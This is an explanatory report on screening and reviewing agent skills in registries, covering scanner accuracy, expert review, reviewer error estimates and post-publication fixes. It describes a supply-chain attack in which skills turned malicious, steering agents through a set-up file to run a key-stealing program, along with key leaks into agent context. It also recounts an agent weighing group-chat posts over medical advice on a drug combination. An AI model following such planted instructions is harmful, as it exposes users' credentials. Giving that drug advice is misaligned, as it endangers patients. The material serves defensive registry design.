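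Many flags look less serious once someone reads the project the skill belongs to. A skill that deletes servers is alarming on its own, but less so in a project for managing test servers. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference reading the project makes.

The researchers first compared the results of five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. The researchers then randomly sampled 3,000 skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 analyser had rated as risky. They could download 2,887 of these, each with the GitHub repository that contained it.

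A language model read parts of each skill, along with the project's introduction and up to three of the project's code files. It assessed whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. The researchers also scored the project's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

That figure probably underestimates how many flags were justified. It counts only cases in which the repository itself looked suspicious, so a bad skill in an otherwise respectable project could be missed. Another measure found weak support from the repository in 121 cases (4.2%), though some of these may just be new or unpopular projects. Counting all of them as suspicious too would raise the total to at most 4.7%.

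Two reviewers checked 20 of the flagged repositories by hand. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both reviewers considered the other 18 benign. A sample of 18 could easily contain no malicious repositories even if one in ten flagged repositories were malicious. The method also doesn't work for most ClawHub skills, because the registry hosts them without a surrounding GitHub project.

Reading a skill's repository cost about one cent, or a fifth of that when the system could reuse stored text. A registry could therefore afford to do this for every flagged skill that has a repository.

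A collection would also need to keep the copy it had checked. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could take over. The stranger could replace a skill after it had passed every check. ClawHub largely avoids this problem by distributing its own copies.

### How accurate newer auditors are

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor designed for small language models that can run on an operator's own computers. Ordinary programs first search all of a skill's files for sensitive behaviour, such as reading keys or contacting a server, and save the surrounding lines. A small model reads SKILL.md and lists the abilities that the stated job should require. The model then uses the findings and this list to decide whether the behaviour is justified.

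Removing the list of expected abilities cut recall on one benchmark from 96.1% to 29.2%, because the model no longer had a standard for judging what it found.

SkillLite did less well on real attacks than on benchmarks that consisted largely of constructed ones. Ou and colleagues tested it on the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed, along with 299 harmless ones:

| Auditor | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per skill |
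|---|---|---|---|
| SkillLite | 73.7% | 4.8% | 19 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87.3% | 16.7% | 94 |
| Skill-Vetter | 89.2% | 23.8% | 32 |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 20.9% | 20.7% | 7 |
| SkillWard | 7.1% | 0.3% | 19 |

In this test, SkillSpector flagged malicious and harmless skills equally often, so its flags did not help distinguish them. It used GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model, and might do better with a stronger one. SkillLite missed about a quarter of the attacks, mostly because the behaviour seemed to fit the skill's stated purpose.

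A scanner's results can vary widely between tests. When Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner without a language model and counted any alert as a flag, it caught 91% of malicious skills and flagged 55% of harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, which used different settings and skills from unfamiliar sources, the scanner caught 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. An operator should therefore test a scanner on a sample of the registry's own submissions, with the settings it will use in practice.

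### Why most flags are false

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, matching the 0.16% that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. Suppose also that its scanner has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, which is better than any auditor in the last table achieved.

The scanner flags 90% of the 160 malicious skills, or 144, and 5% of the 99,840 harmless ones, or 4,992. So only 144 of its 5,136 flags are correct, a precision of 2.8%.

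In general, if π is the share of skills that are malicious, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Because so few skills are malicious, the false positive rate matters far more than recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 3.1%. For half of its flags to be correct, the scanner would have to wrongly flag only about 0.14% of harmless skills, or one in 700.

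Precision is higher on benchmarks because a much larger share of their skills are malicious. In the test on real attacks, where about a third of the skills were malicious, SkillLite had a precision of 89%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision in this registry would be 2.4%. VirusTotal wrongly flagged only four of 4,000 harmless skills in the *MalSkillBench* test and had a precision of 99.5%, but by the same calculation its precision in this registry would be 26%.

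The precision of the scanner in the example also depends on the share of skills that are malicious, which varies by registry and over time. If that share were 11.9%, as Koi found on ClawHub in February 2026, the precision would be 71%. A registry under attack can therefore reasonably hold back many more skills than it would at other times.

### What a second check adds

The registry could run a second check on the 5,136 flagged skills and act only on those that fail both. If the second check had the same recall and false positive rate as the first, and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would confirm about 130 of the 144 malicious skills and 250 of the 4,992 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 2.8% to 34%, and people would have about 380 skills to examine instead of more than 5,000. However, overall recall would fall from 90% to 81%.

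If the registry instead flagged every skill that fails either check, it would catch 158 of the 160 malicious skills but wrongly flag 9,734 harmless ones, for a precision of 1.6%.

Real scanners wrongly flag some of the same skills. In the data from Koc and colleagues, ClawHub's pattern rules flagged 10.7% of the skills that SkillSpector had flagged and 2.7% of the rest. Hardly any of these skills had malicious verdicts, so the overlap comes mostly from features of non-malicious skills that trigger both scanners. If the two checks in the example overlapped in the same way, the second would repeat about 17% of the first one's false flags instead of 5%.

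The table shows how quickly this reduces the benefit, assuming that the second check still confirms 130 malicious skills:

| Share of false flags repeated | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 250 | 34% |
| 17% | 868 | 13% |
| 50% | 2,496 | 4.9% |
| 100% | 4,992 | 2.5% |

In the last row, the second check has removed no false flags and has lost 14 malicious skills.

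Two language models that read the same SKILL.md are likely to make many of the same errors, especially if one is also given the other's verdict. A better second check uses different evidence, such as a sandbox run or the surrounding repository. Reading the repositories for all 5,136 flagged skills would cost about $50 at the price Holzbauer and colleagues paid. Their study does not show how many malicious skills this check would wrongly clear, so an operator should test it on known attacks first.

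### What to block, review or publish with a warning

A registry should block a skill automatically only when the evidence needs almost no interpretation. Otherwise, false flags will shut out many honest authors. The following rule is one way to do this:

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Block | A file is identical to one that a person has confirmed as malicious, or a sandbox run sends a planted key to an address the skill does not disclose |
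| Hold for a person | Two checks that use different evidence flag the same behaviour, or the skill contradicts its own declaration of tools and permissions |
| Publish with a warning | The skill has a risky ability that it discloses and needs, or one check raises a concern that a second, different check does not confirm |
| Publish | No check finds a significant problem |

More than a third of the skills that VirusTotal flagged were clean according to ClawScan, so a single antivirus detection is not on the list of reasons to block. A skill should stay unpublished until its checks finish, as on ClawHub. Blocks can be mistaken, so authors need a way to challenge them. OpenClaw lifts holds on ClawHub when it confirms a false positive.

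Reviewers should also examine a small random sample of the skills that pass, so that the operator can learn what the scanners miss. Xiong and Zhang's results suggest that the scanners miss a lot.

Warnings work only if they are rare and specific. If a registry showed a warning for every SkillSpector flag, nearly half of its skills would have one and users would soon ignore them. If the expense skill declares that it emails failed files and asks the user's permission first, the registry could publish it with the warning "This skill can send your expense reports to the maintainer", which is more useful than "medium risk".

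## Organising expert review

A registry that holds suspicious skills for human review needs reviewers who can judge them. For many skills, that means both someone who knows the work itself, such as a pharmacist or an accountant, and someone who knows security.

### What experts catch and what they miss

Suppose a skill calculates paracetamol doses for children and uses 150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of 15. A malware scanner would miss the error, but a pharmacist would notice it at once. A good language model might notice too, since many books give the correct dose. Experts have a bigger advantage over models when the facts have changed and few people have written about the change. If a hospital switches to a syrup that is twice as strong, a skill that gives doses in millilitres will double every dose, and perhaps only someone who works there would know about the switch.

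Experts also recognise steps that sound sensible but are unsafe. A skill might delete old backups to free up space before it makes a new one. Every command works, and the skill passes its tests, but a system administrator would see that if the new backup fails, there may be no backup left.

Such steps also occur in recorded runs. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 machine-written agent runs labelled for safety. In one of them, an agent checks whether a user can combine lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, with potassium supplements. A medical source warns that the combination can raise blood potassium too far. The agent also reads posts from a Telegram group whose members report no problems, and concludes that the combination is viable with monitoring. A doctor would see that the agent gave the posts too much weight, even though a program could confirm that it consulted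 every source the user asked for.

An expert who only reads an entry can miss many problems. A bundled script may do something the instructions don't mention, a web page the skill depends on may change after the review, and an argument may be consistent but wrong.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *VADE*, measured this last problem with language models as the reviewers. The VADE system generates professional tasks with reference answers. One agent writes an answer, and another works out its own from the same evidence without seeing the first. Comparing the answers exposed 133 defects. Agents that only read the faulty answers, looking for mistakes, correctly identified 57% of the defects after two readings and missed 32% entirely. They did especially badly when the evidence also supported a second reasonable answer, missing 16 of 28 such defects.

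The test favours working the answer out again, because it includes only defects found that way. People may also do better or worse than models. Still, the test gives a pharmacist good reason to calculate the doses for a few invented patients before looking at the skill's results.

### Competing teams and unanimous panels

*VeriWeb* (2025) is a collection of 302 web research tasks with recordings of people completing them. Its creators paid $50 for each recording and had it reviewed in four steps:

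1. Two teams of two reviewers examine the recording separately, without seeing each other's comments.
2. The team with the more thorough and useful comments receives $16 of a $20 bonus, and the other team receives $4.
3. The person who made the recording revises it in response to both sets of comments. Most recordings need no more than two rounds.
4. A reviewer who took no part in the earlier steps checks the result and can reject it.

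Separate teams are more likely to notice different things than one team that discusses everything. The bonus discourages reviewers from approving a recording without looking, but it may also encourage them to pad their comments with trivial complaints. If both teams do poor work, one of them still gets $16.

In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule. Twenty experts wrote 138 tasks for testing agents, and a separate panel of four experts reviewed them all. If any of the four objected to a task, it went back for revision and another review.

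Requiring unanimous approval keeps out more bad entries but also sends back more good ones. Suppose each of four experts misses 30% of bad tasks and wrongly objects to 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent. All four would miss only 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of the bad tasks, but at least one would object to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, of the good ones. Discussion before the vote reduces this protection, because the last person to object may give way to the others.

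Both papers describe how the reviewers worked, but neither reports how often they missed errors. Li, Shi and colleagues report that experts and a language-model judge agreed closely on scores for agents' work, but this is not evidence of how accurate the panel's reviews were.

A sample task in *VeriWeb* passed review even though it gives 1906 as the year the Lusitania sank. The ship was launched that year and sank in 1915. The task's final answer is a different ship, the Vasa, so the mistake doesn't affect the score. A model trained on the intermediate answers could still learn the wrong date. One mistake can't establish an error rate, but the review rules may have made such mistakes easier to miss. Reviewers also had to check that the annotator had highlighted each key fact with the mouse and that no page showed more than three advertisements, and a wrong date can pass both checks.

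### What audits have found

Audits of finished datasets give better evidence of how many errors remain. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports on programming tasks that agents assembled, and *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) on labels for whether a data analysis step should go ahead. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses experts' corrections to 50 bioinformatics tasks.

| Source | What experts examined | What they found |
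|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 186 finance tasks | Confirmed problems in 12 (6.5%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 50 law tasks | A problem in 1 (2%) |
| *Benchmark Factory* | 30 programming tasks | 6 of poor quality (20%) |
| *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* | 50 bioinformatics tasks | 24 problems in 17 tasks (34%) |
| *DMAIC-Bench* | 60 labels | 5 that they disagreed with (8%) |
| Li, Luo and colleagues | 1,000 agent runs | 5 wrong verdicts of safe or unsafe (0.5%) |

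The rates differ partly because the auditors counted different things. In nine of the 12 faulty finance tasks, the scoring rules demanded something the question had not asked for. Only one of the 12 had a misstatement or omission in its reference answer. Experts in *Benchmark Factory* found a similar fault when they checked 58 automatic verdicts on agents' work. Five verdicts were wrong, and in all five the agent had been marked as failing for leaving out details that the task never mentioned. A reviewer who checks only whether each statement is true will miss faults like these.

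These counts include only the errors that the auditors found, and nobody knows how many they missed. *Benchmark Factory* used one expert per task, so there is no way to tell how often a second expert would have disagreed. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) shows how to estimate this with little extra work. One data engineer classified 660 items, and the team then measured agreement between annotators on a random sample of 50.

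Researchers usually report agreement as kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the sample of 50, kappa was 0.85 for whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault and 0.76 for the exact type of error.

Kappa matters because raw agreement can be misleadingly high when most entries are good. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the two finance reviewers agreed on 94.1% of tasks. But both passed nearly every task, so chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, and kappa was only 0.40.

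### How much reading a registry can afford

The scanner in the earlier example flagged 5,136 of a registry's 100,000 skills. Reading them at 30 minutes each, the minimum Li and colleagues set for SkillsBench, would take 2,568 hours, or 321 eight-hour days. Only 144 of these skills are malicious, so reviewers would read for about 18 hours per malicious skill, even if they recognised every one. Having two people read each skill would double the time.

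Experts cannot read every entry. At half an hour each, the 33,692 skills dated to the busiest day in the SkillsBench data would take 16,846 hours to review, which is an eight-hour day for about 2,100 people. Most of those people would not be needed the following week.

First estimates can also be far too low. A contractor expected to spend 1,960 hours on the 850 recorded demonstrations in *AgentHorizon* (2026). Annotation alone took 3,400 hours, and the contractor attributed the overrun to extra review passes during calibration.

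### What to read first

Reviewers should start with the entries where a correct decision matters most. Let p be the probability that an entry is bad, H the harm each time someone uses a bad entry, and B the benefit each time someone uses a good one. If the registry publishes the entry unread, the expected loss per use is pH. If it withholds the entry, the expected loss is (1 − p)B. Without a review, the best it can do is choose the smaller loss. A reviewer who always judges correctly would remove that loss, so over R expected uses the review is worth

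V = R × min(pH, (1 − p)B).

Dividing V by the reading time gives the order of priority. Here are four invented skills that take equally long to read, with B set to 1:

| Skill | Chance it is bad | Harm per use | Expected uses | Until someone reads it | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-dose calculator | 2% | 500 | 1,000 | Withhold | 980 |
| Expense reports | 10% | 5 | 1,000 | Publish | 500 |
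| Text formatter | 1% | 2 | 20,000 | Publish | 400 |
| Near-copy of known malware | 99% | 500 | 5,000 | Withhold | 50 |

The dose calculator ranks first for expert review even though it is probably fine, and the malware ranks last because the registry can block it with little doubt. These numbers are guesses, and real reviewers make mistakes, but an operator needs only a rough ranking.

Download counts can help estimate a skill's reach. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular 1% of ClawHub's skills received 21% of all downloads, and the top 10% received 47%. Reading the top 1%, about 650 skills, would take roughly 326 hours. Reading the next 9% would take nine times as long and cover only another 26% of downloads. However, attackers can inflate their download counts, and new skills have no downloads. A registry could therefore schedule a review when a skill passes a certain number of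 downloads and investigate sudden jumps.

Harm is harder to estimate from a skill's text. Xiong and Zhang searched for signs of 12 privileged abilities, such as running commands or reading credentials. Of the skills they could examine, 85% showed signs of at least one, so a queue of all such skills would be nearly as long as the registry. Only 25% showed signs of four or more. They suggest ordering the queue by these signs once someone has measured how accurate the search is, and putting unreadable skills in a separate queue instead of treating them as clean.

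To address uncertain cases, Koc and colleagues suggest giving extra attention to skills that only one scanner flagged, skills with conflicting scanner results, and skills that ClawScan rated clean despite a warning. They also propose that reviewers record separate findings, including the skill's stated purpose, what it does, what access it has and where it sends data. For the expense skill that emails failed files, a reviewer might write "adds up expenses; sends files to the maintainer; does not ask first". A second reviewer can check these points much more easily than the single word "suspicious".

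### Measuring the reviewers

An operator can measure reviewers' recall the same way as a secret scanner's, by planting known bad entries in the queue without telling the reviewers which they are. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50, the estimated recall is 70%, with a margin of error from about 56% to 81%. The operator should also include known good entries, because a reviewer who rejects everything has perfect recall. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, and the planted entries must never reach the public collection. The operator should report recall separately for each kind of error, because a pharmacist might catch every wrong dose but miss every stolen password.

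Two reviewers with 70% recall each miss 30% of bad entries. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Shared blind spots raise this figure. Suppose 20% of the errors are of a kind that neither reviewer recognises, and each misses 12.5% of the others. Each still has an overall miss rate of 30%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But together they miss

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 21%.

A third reviewer with the same training would reduce this only to about 20%. A reviewer from another field might reduce it much further, so a pharmacist and a security specialist are a better pair for reviewing a medical skill than two pharmacists.

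An operator can also estimate how many errors remain without planting any. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a collection, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 20 of the first one's 40, which suggests a recall of about 50%. If the 30 errors the second reviewer found are half the total, there are about 60:

N = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

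The calculation also assumes independent reviewers. If both find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. If one reads scripts and the other reads instructions, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. The errors also need to be confirmed first, since a false alarm from one reviewer will rarely appear on the other's list.

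The finance audit shows how uncertain the result can be. One reviewer flagged 14 tasks and the other flagged five, with four in common. This gives an estimate of 14 × 5 / 4 = 17.5 faulty tasks, including the 15 they had flagged. If they had shared only three, the estimate would have been 23. One of the reviewers then checked the flags against the sources and found that three of the 15 were wrong.

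### Weighting reviewers of unknown accuracy

Often an operator has several verdicts on each entry but no answer key. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for this situation, with doctors who assess the same patients as their example. It estimates the reviewers' accuracy and the correct labels together:

1. Give every entry a provisional label, such as the majority verdict.
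2. Use these labels to estimate each reviewer's recall, r, and false positive rate, f.
3. Use the estimated rates to recalculate the probability that each entry is bad.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

The third step starts with the prior odds that an entry is bad and multiplies them by r / f for each reviewer who flagged the entry and by (1 − r) / (1 − f) for each reviewer who passed it.

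Suppose 10% of entries are bad, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. Anna has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Ben and Carla each have a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%. If only Anna flags an entry, the odds become

(1/9) × (0.9/0.05) × (0.4/0.8) × (0.4/0.8) = 0.5,

which is a probability of 33%. If Ben and Carla flag an entry and Anna passes it, the probability is only about 10%. A majority vote would accept the first entry and reject the second, although the first is more than three times as likely to be bad.

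The method normally needs at least three reviewers, because the verdicts of two don't contain enough information on their own to estimate everyone's error rates. It also assumes that reviewers make errors independently. If Ben and Carla make the same mistakes, the method can treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and wrongly lower Anna's weight. Planted entries help because the operator can set their labels in advance.

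The same approach can combine results from programs. Koc and colleagues treat ClawHub's scanners as sources of unknown accuracy and suggest combining their results statistically as a baseline. The caution about shared errors also applies to scanners.

### Quick approvals

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's decision over their own judgement. Mozilla.ai discusses it in *First Line of Defense for cq*, an article about its tool cq, which lets coding agents share solutions to problems they have met. An agent writes up a solution, and a developer glances at it and clicks to approve it. Mozilla.ai warns that access keys and personal details can get past review this way.

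VIBE✓, a framework by the designer Lauren Mushro, deliberately slows approval. It classes each proposed solution as clean, a soft concern or a hard finding. The developer sees a reason for each soft concern and a rewritten version for each hard finding. A checklist covers what the solution might expose, whether its effects match its purpose, what its blind spots are and how it handles unusual cases. In one example, an agent fixes a memory leak by removing a loop that looked redundant. The program runs faster, but the loop had been checking users' input, and attackers can now reach the database.

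Mozilla.ai reports no measurements of whether the checklist works, and it admits that a developer with a deadline may still approve things without reading them. The rewritten version could cause the same problem, because it is another machine suggestion with an approval button.

Surveys and review records suggest that quick approvals are common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The rate was almost as high among those who carefully reviewed agents' code (61%) as among the others (67%). People who review code carefully may therefore still be careless with permissions, which matters for skills that contain both.

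Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' changes in the first half of their reviewing period and 36.8% in the second. When reviews were ordered by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people declined over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

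Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but agents may also have written better code over time, and the study did not measure code quality. Fewer comments are weak evidence that reviewers made less effort, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to say. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean longer queues, slower reading or both.

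The ATBench audit may show a related effect. Two people independently reviewed each run with its existing labels, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers changed about 13% of the labels for how an agent had failed. In a separate test, three annotators labelled 50 unsafe runs themselves, and their answers differed from the final labels 33% of the time. People may accept a label they have been shown more readily than they would choose it. But many of these categories are close in meaning, so some original labels could have been acceptable without being anyone's first choice.

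Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person. Planting entries known to be bad would make those checks more informative, since a run of 50 approvals could be correct, but not if it included three of the planted entries. Reviewers should also record their verdict before they see a scanner's. When an author updates a skill, the registry can show the reviewer which lines have changed.

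### Language models as assistants

A model can read every entry in a queue, which human reviewers can't. Chen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra review 50 of the finance tasks the experts had examined. Both found all five problems the experts had found. Claude Fable 5.2 also raised nine false alarms and GPT-6 Astra raised seven, mostly because they treated equivalent wording or ordinary formatting requirements as unfair.

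Five problems are too few to establish high recall. A model that catches only 55% of problems would catch all five about 5% of the time. The false positive rates of 20% and 16% are manageable for 50 tasks, but in a registry where few entries are bad, nearly all the flags would be false, as in the earlier scanner calculation. Chen and colleagues recommend these models as a first screen, with an expert checking what they flag.

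Other comparisons are less favourable. In *DMAIC-Bench*, three language models agreed only moderately with the experts and disagreed with each other. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two groups of people and two models judged the same 104 cases. Kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups but only 0.19 to 0.32 between people and models. The estimated rate of benchmark errors ranged from 7.7% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 20.2% with one of the human groups. The human groups also differed from each other, as the second group's estimate was 13.5%.

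A model may be most useful when it gives the expert something to check. It can find the line that sends data to a server, list what has changed since the last version, or look up the current guideline for a dose. It can also attempt the task without the skill so the expert can compare the results, much as VADE compares two independent answers. If the dose calculator gives 3,000 milligrams for a 20-kilogram child and the model gives 300, the pharmacist knows to check the dose calculation, even before knowing which answer is right.

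## Handling flags, corrections and removals after publication

A pharmacist approves one version of a dose calculator on a particular day. A month later, the hospital may switch to a stronger syrup, or the author may upload a new file.

Other faults appear only when people use the entry. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP and found 520 that exposed passwords or access keys. The most common fault was a leftover debugging line that printed a key. An agent's harness copies printed output into the context window, so someone who questions the agent may be able to get a key that an ordinary program would show only on the user's own screen or in a log. A collection therefore has to keep taking complaints and correcting or withdrawing entries for as long as people use it.

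### Clean skills that turned malicious

In July 2026 an attacker published harmless skills on skills.sh and changed them once people were installing them. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account called karli-paperclip. The account's owner copied the whole project behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an organisation named getpaperclipai (the real one is paperclipai).

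| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies the Paperclip project |
| 5 July | Skills.sh shows the first installs, and the skills are still exact copies of the real ones |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a set-up guide that has agents download and run a program that steals access keys |
| 30 July | The attacker adds a script that starts the download automatically during installation |
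| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them |

A reviewer who checked the skills on 5 July would have found no fault in them. Even after 11 July, the main skill files described only legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in a separate file, which the agent opened when it needed to install Paperclip. Several skills directed the agent to this file through another skill. On a Mac or Linux computer, the program searched 127 locations for keys and other credentials.

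TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads for the family in its headline. The figure comes from Zenity Labs, which added up the install counters of all the skills in the family and warned that the total does not count separate users. Several skills had about 300,000 installs each, roughly a sixth of the total. If most users installed the family as a set, there were roughly 300,000 installations, some of which may have been repeats by the same person. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attack harmed. It belongs to Zenity, which sells protection for agents, so it had a reason to emphasise the larger number, although it explained the number's limits.

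A registry that scanned every new version might have caught the change on 11 July. But a skill can pass a scan and turn harmful later, when its author rewrites a web page the skill uses, as Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

The attacker also benefited from the popularity the skills had gained while they were clean. The skills were eighth on the site's trending list on the day they became malicious. A registry can limit this advantage by attaching approvals and ratings to a version's digest, so that a changed file starts without them.

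### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented dispute over errors in a crowdsourced collection concerns test questions rather than skills. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions for language models, contributed by specialists in many fields. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam* how the organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, had experts review the submissions. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The rule saved experts a lot of time, but it meant the most complicated solutions could receive the least checking.

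After releasing the Humanity's Last Exam questions in January 2025, the organisers ran a bug bounty, a public scheme for reporting errors. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, it lasted until 21 March, and the organisers replaced the faulty questions before finalising the set at 2,500 on 3 April. They also had experts audit samples of the questions.

Outside experts still found many problems. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, compared the biology and chemistry answers with published research. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and released a smaller set that it had vetted. The organisers replied in a revised version of their paper with lower figures:

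| Who checked | Subjects | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | The answer was wrong or misleading according to published research | About 29% |
| Organisers | All | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with the answer | 18% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | A single expert disagreed with the answer | 25% |

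The organisers' figure for biology, chemistry and health rises from 18% to 25% when a single dissenting expert is enough to count a question as bad. Much of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's could therefore come from the counting rule. None of these figures is strictly an error rate, because an expert can be wrong to object, and experts who all accept an answer can share its author's mistake. Phan and colleagues also planned a version called HLE-Rolling that would keep changing after release.

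The journal *Nature* published the benchmark in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). A month later, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, released the results of a check of all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the explanation, while several language models attempted it eight times each. A second group of experts then weighed the evidence. For questions that looked repairable, two teams proposed corrections independently, and another expert chose between them or combined them. The results were:

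| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as released | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some repairs changed only the explanation, so these figures do not mean that 46% of the answers were wrong. The models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions had a fault in the question or answer itself. GPT-5.2 rose about 10 points on all the text questions, from 33.4% to 43.3%, and about 38 points on those where the repair had changed the question or the answer, from 14.4% to 52.5%. If its score changed only on that second group, the group made up about 10/38, or 26%, of the text questions. That is well above the organisers' 15.4%, and it leaves out the questions that nobody could settle. However, Zhai and colleagues used models' attempts as evidence to find faults, which could favour corrections that models agree with.

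Some corrections are debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question asked how often the target accepts a word if the same model fills both roles. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because chips can round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has seen the rounding errors on real hardware might reasonably appeal.

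Zhai and colleagues kept the uncertain questions and labelled each with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. A registry could likewise keep and label a disputed skill if the likely harm is small. For example, it could state that two users report wrong totals for Swiss bank files and ask for help from someone who knows those files. The note would help avoid misleading users and preserve information that would be lost if the registry quietly deleted the skill.

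### How cq collects confirmations and flags

A bug bounty depends on people who go looking for errors, whereas Mozilla.ai's cq would collect reports from agents as they work. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) explains the design with an example involving the payment service Stripe. An agent discovers that Stripe sometimes returns a success code for a request it has rejected for exceeding the rate limit, and proposes an entry with a summary, a fuller explanation and a recommended action.

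The entry goes into the agent's own store at once. A person must approve it before it enters the organisation's shared store, and again before it enters a public one. Other agents search these stores before starting unfamiliar work. They confirm entries whose advice works and flag those they find wrong or outdated.

Confirmations raise an entry's confidence score, which begins to fall if nobody confirms the entry for 90 days. This would lower the scores of outdated entries even if nobody reported the change that made them wrong. It would also lower the scores of correct entries about rarely used tools, so a low score would not always indicate a problem. An entry can name the newer one that replaces it. If someone flagged a public entry, the organisations that contributed to it would receive a notice.

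Reputation works in a similar way. A contributor gains it when others confirm the contributor's entries, and a reviewer loses it if users often flag entries that the reviewer approved. New contributors could propose entries but not review them.

A dishonest contributor could attempt a Sybil attack, posing as hundreds of users to confirm a false entry. Under Wilson's proposal, the system would verify which organisation runs each agent and count organisations separately from confirmations, so three confirmations from three organisations could outweigh 800 from two. It would also look for anyone who contributes an unusual amount on one subject, and people would review entries before they became public.

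Wilson also considers making it easy to confirm claims and hard to submit new ones. This would discourage floods of false entries, but it would also make false confirmations easy. The protection would then depend largely on how hard it is to register a fake organisation.

Most of these protections were only planned when Mozilla.ai announced cq, which it began building in March 2026. The announcement, *cq*, lists a working plugin for two coding agents, a local store, a way to share entries within a team and a page for human review. Confidence scores, reputation and other trust signals were still ideas. The Stripe entry in Wilson's example has 847 confirmations from 312 organisations and a confidence of 0.94, but these numbers are illustrative and don't come from the system.

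### When the confirming agents share a model

Many confirmations may be worth little if the agents all use the same model. Suppose an entry is as likely to be right as wrong, and agents confirm 90% of right entries and 30% of wrong ones. Each independent confirmation multiplies the odds that the entry is right by 3 (0.9/0.3), so three confirmations raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the three agents make exactly the same mistakes, the second and third confirmations add nothing, and the probability is only 75%.

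Counting organisations does not solve this, because 312 organisations could all use the same two or three models. Wilson's proposed format records the number of organisations behind an entry but has no field for the models they use.

This is more serious when nothing outside the model tests the claim. An agent that sends a request to Stripe's server and reports whether it returned the success code provides real evidence, whichever model the agent uses. An entry about reading dates in expense reports has no such outside test. If a model takes 3/11 to mean 11 March, its agents will all produce a total without an error message and confirm that the advice works.

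Human review helps only partly. Wilson acknowledges that a reviewer can judge whether an entry looks correct and safe but cannot recreate the conditions in which the agent made the discovery. A reviewer who sees hundreds of confirmations may also trust them too readily, a form of automation bias.

An operator could ask each agent to name its model and harness when it confirms an entry, and count all agents with the same model as one source. The operator could also give more weight to confirmations that include the server's reply or a test result. Agents with different models can still share errors, since developers train many models on much of the same text.

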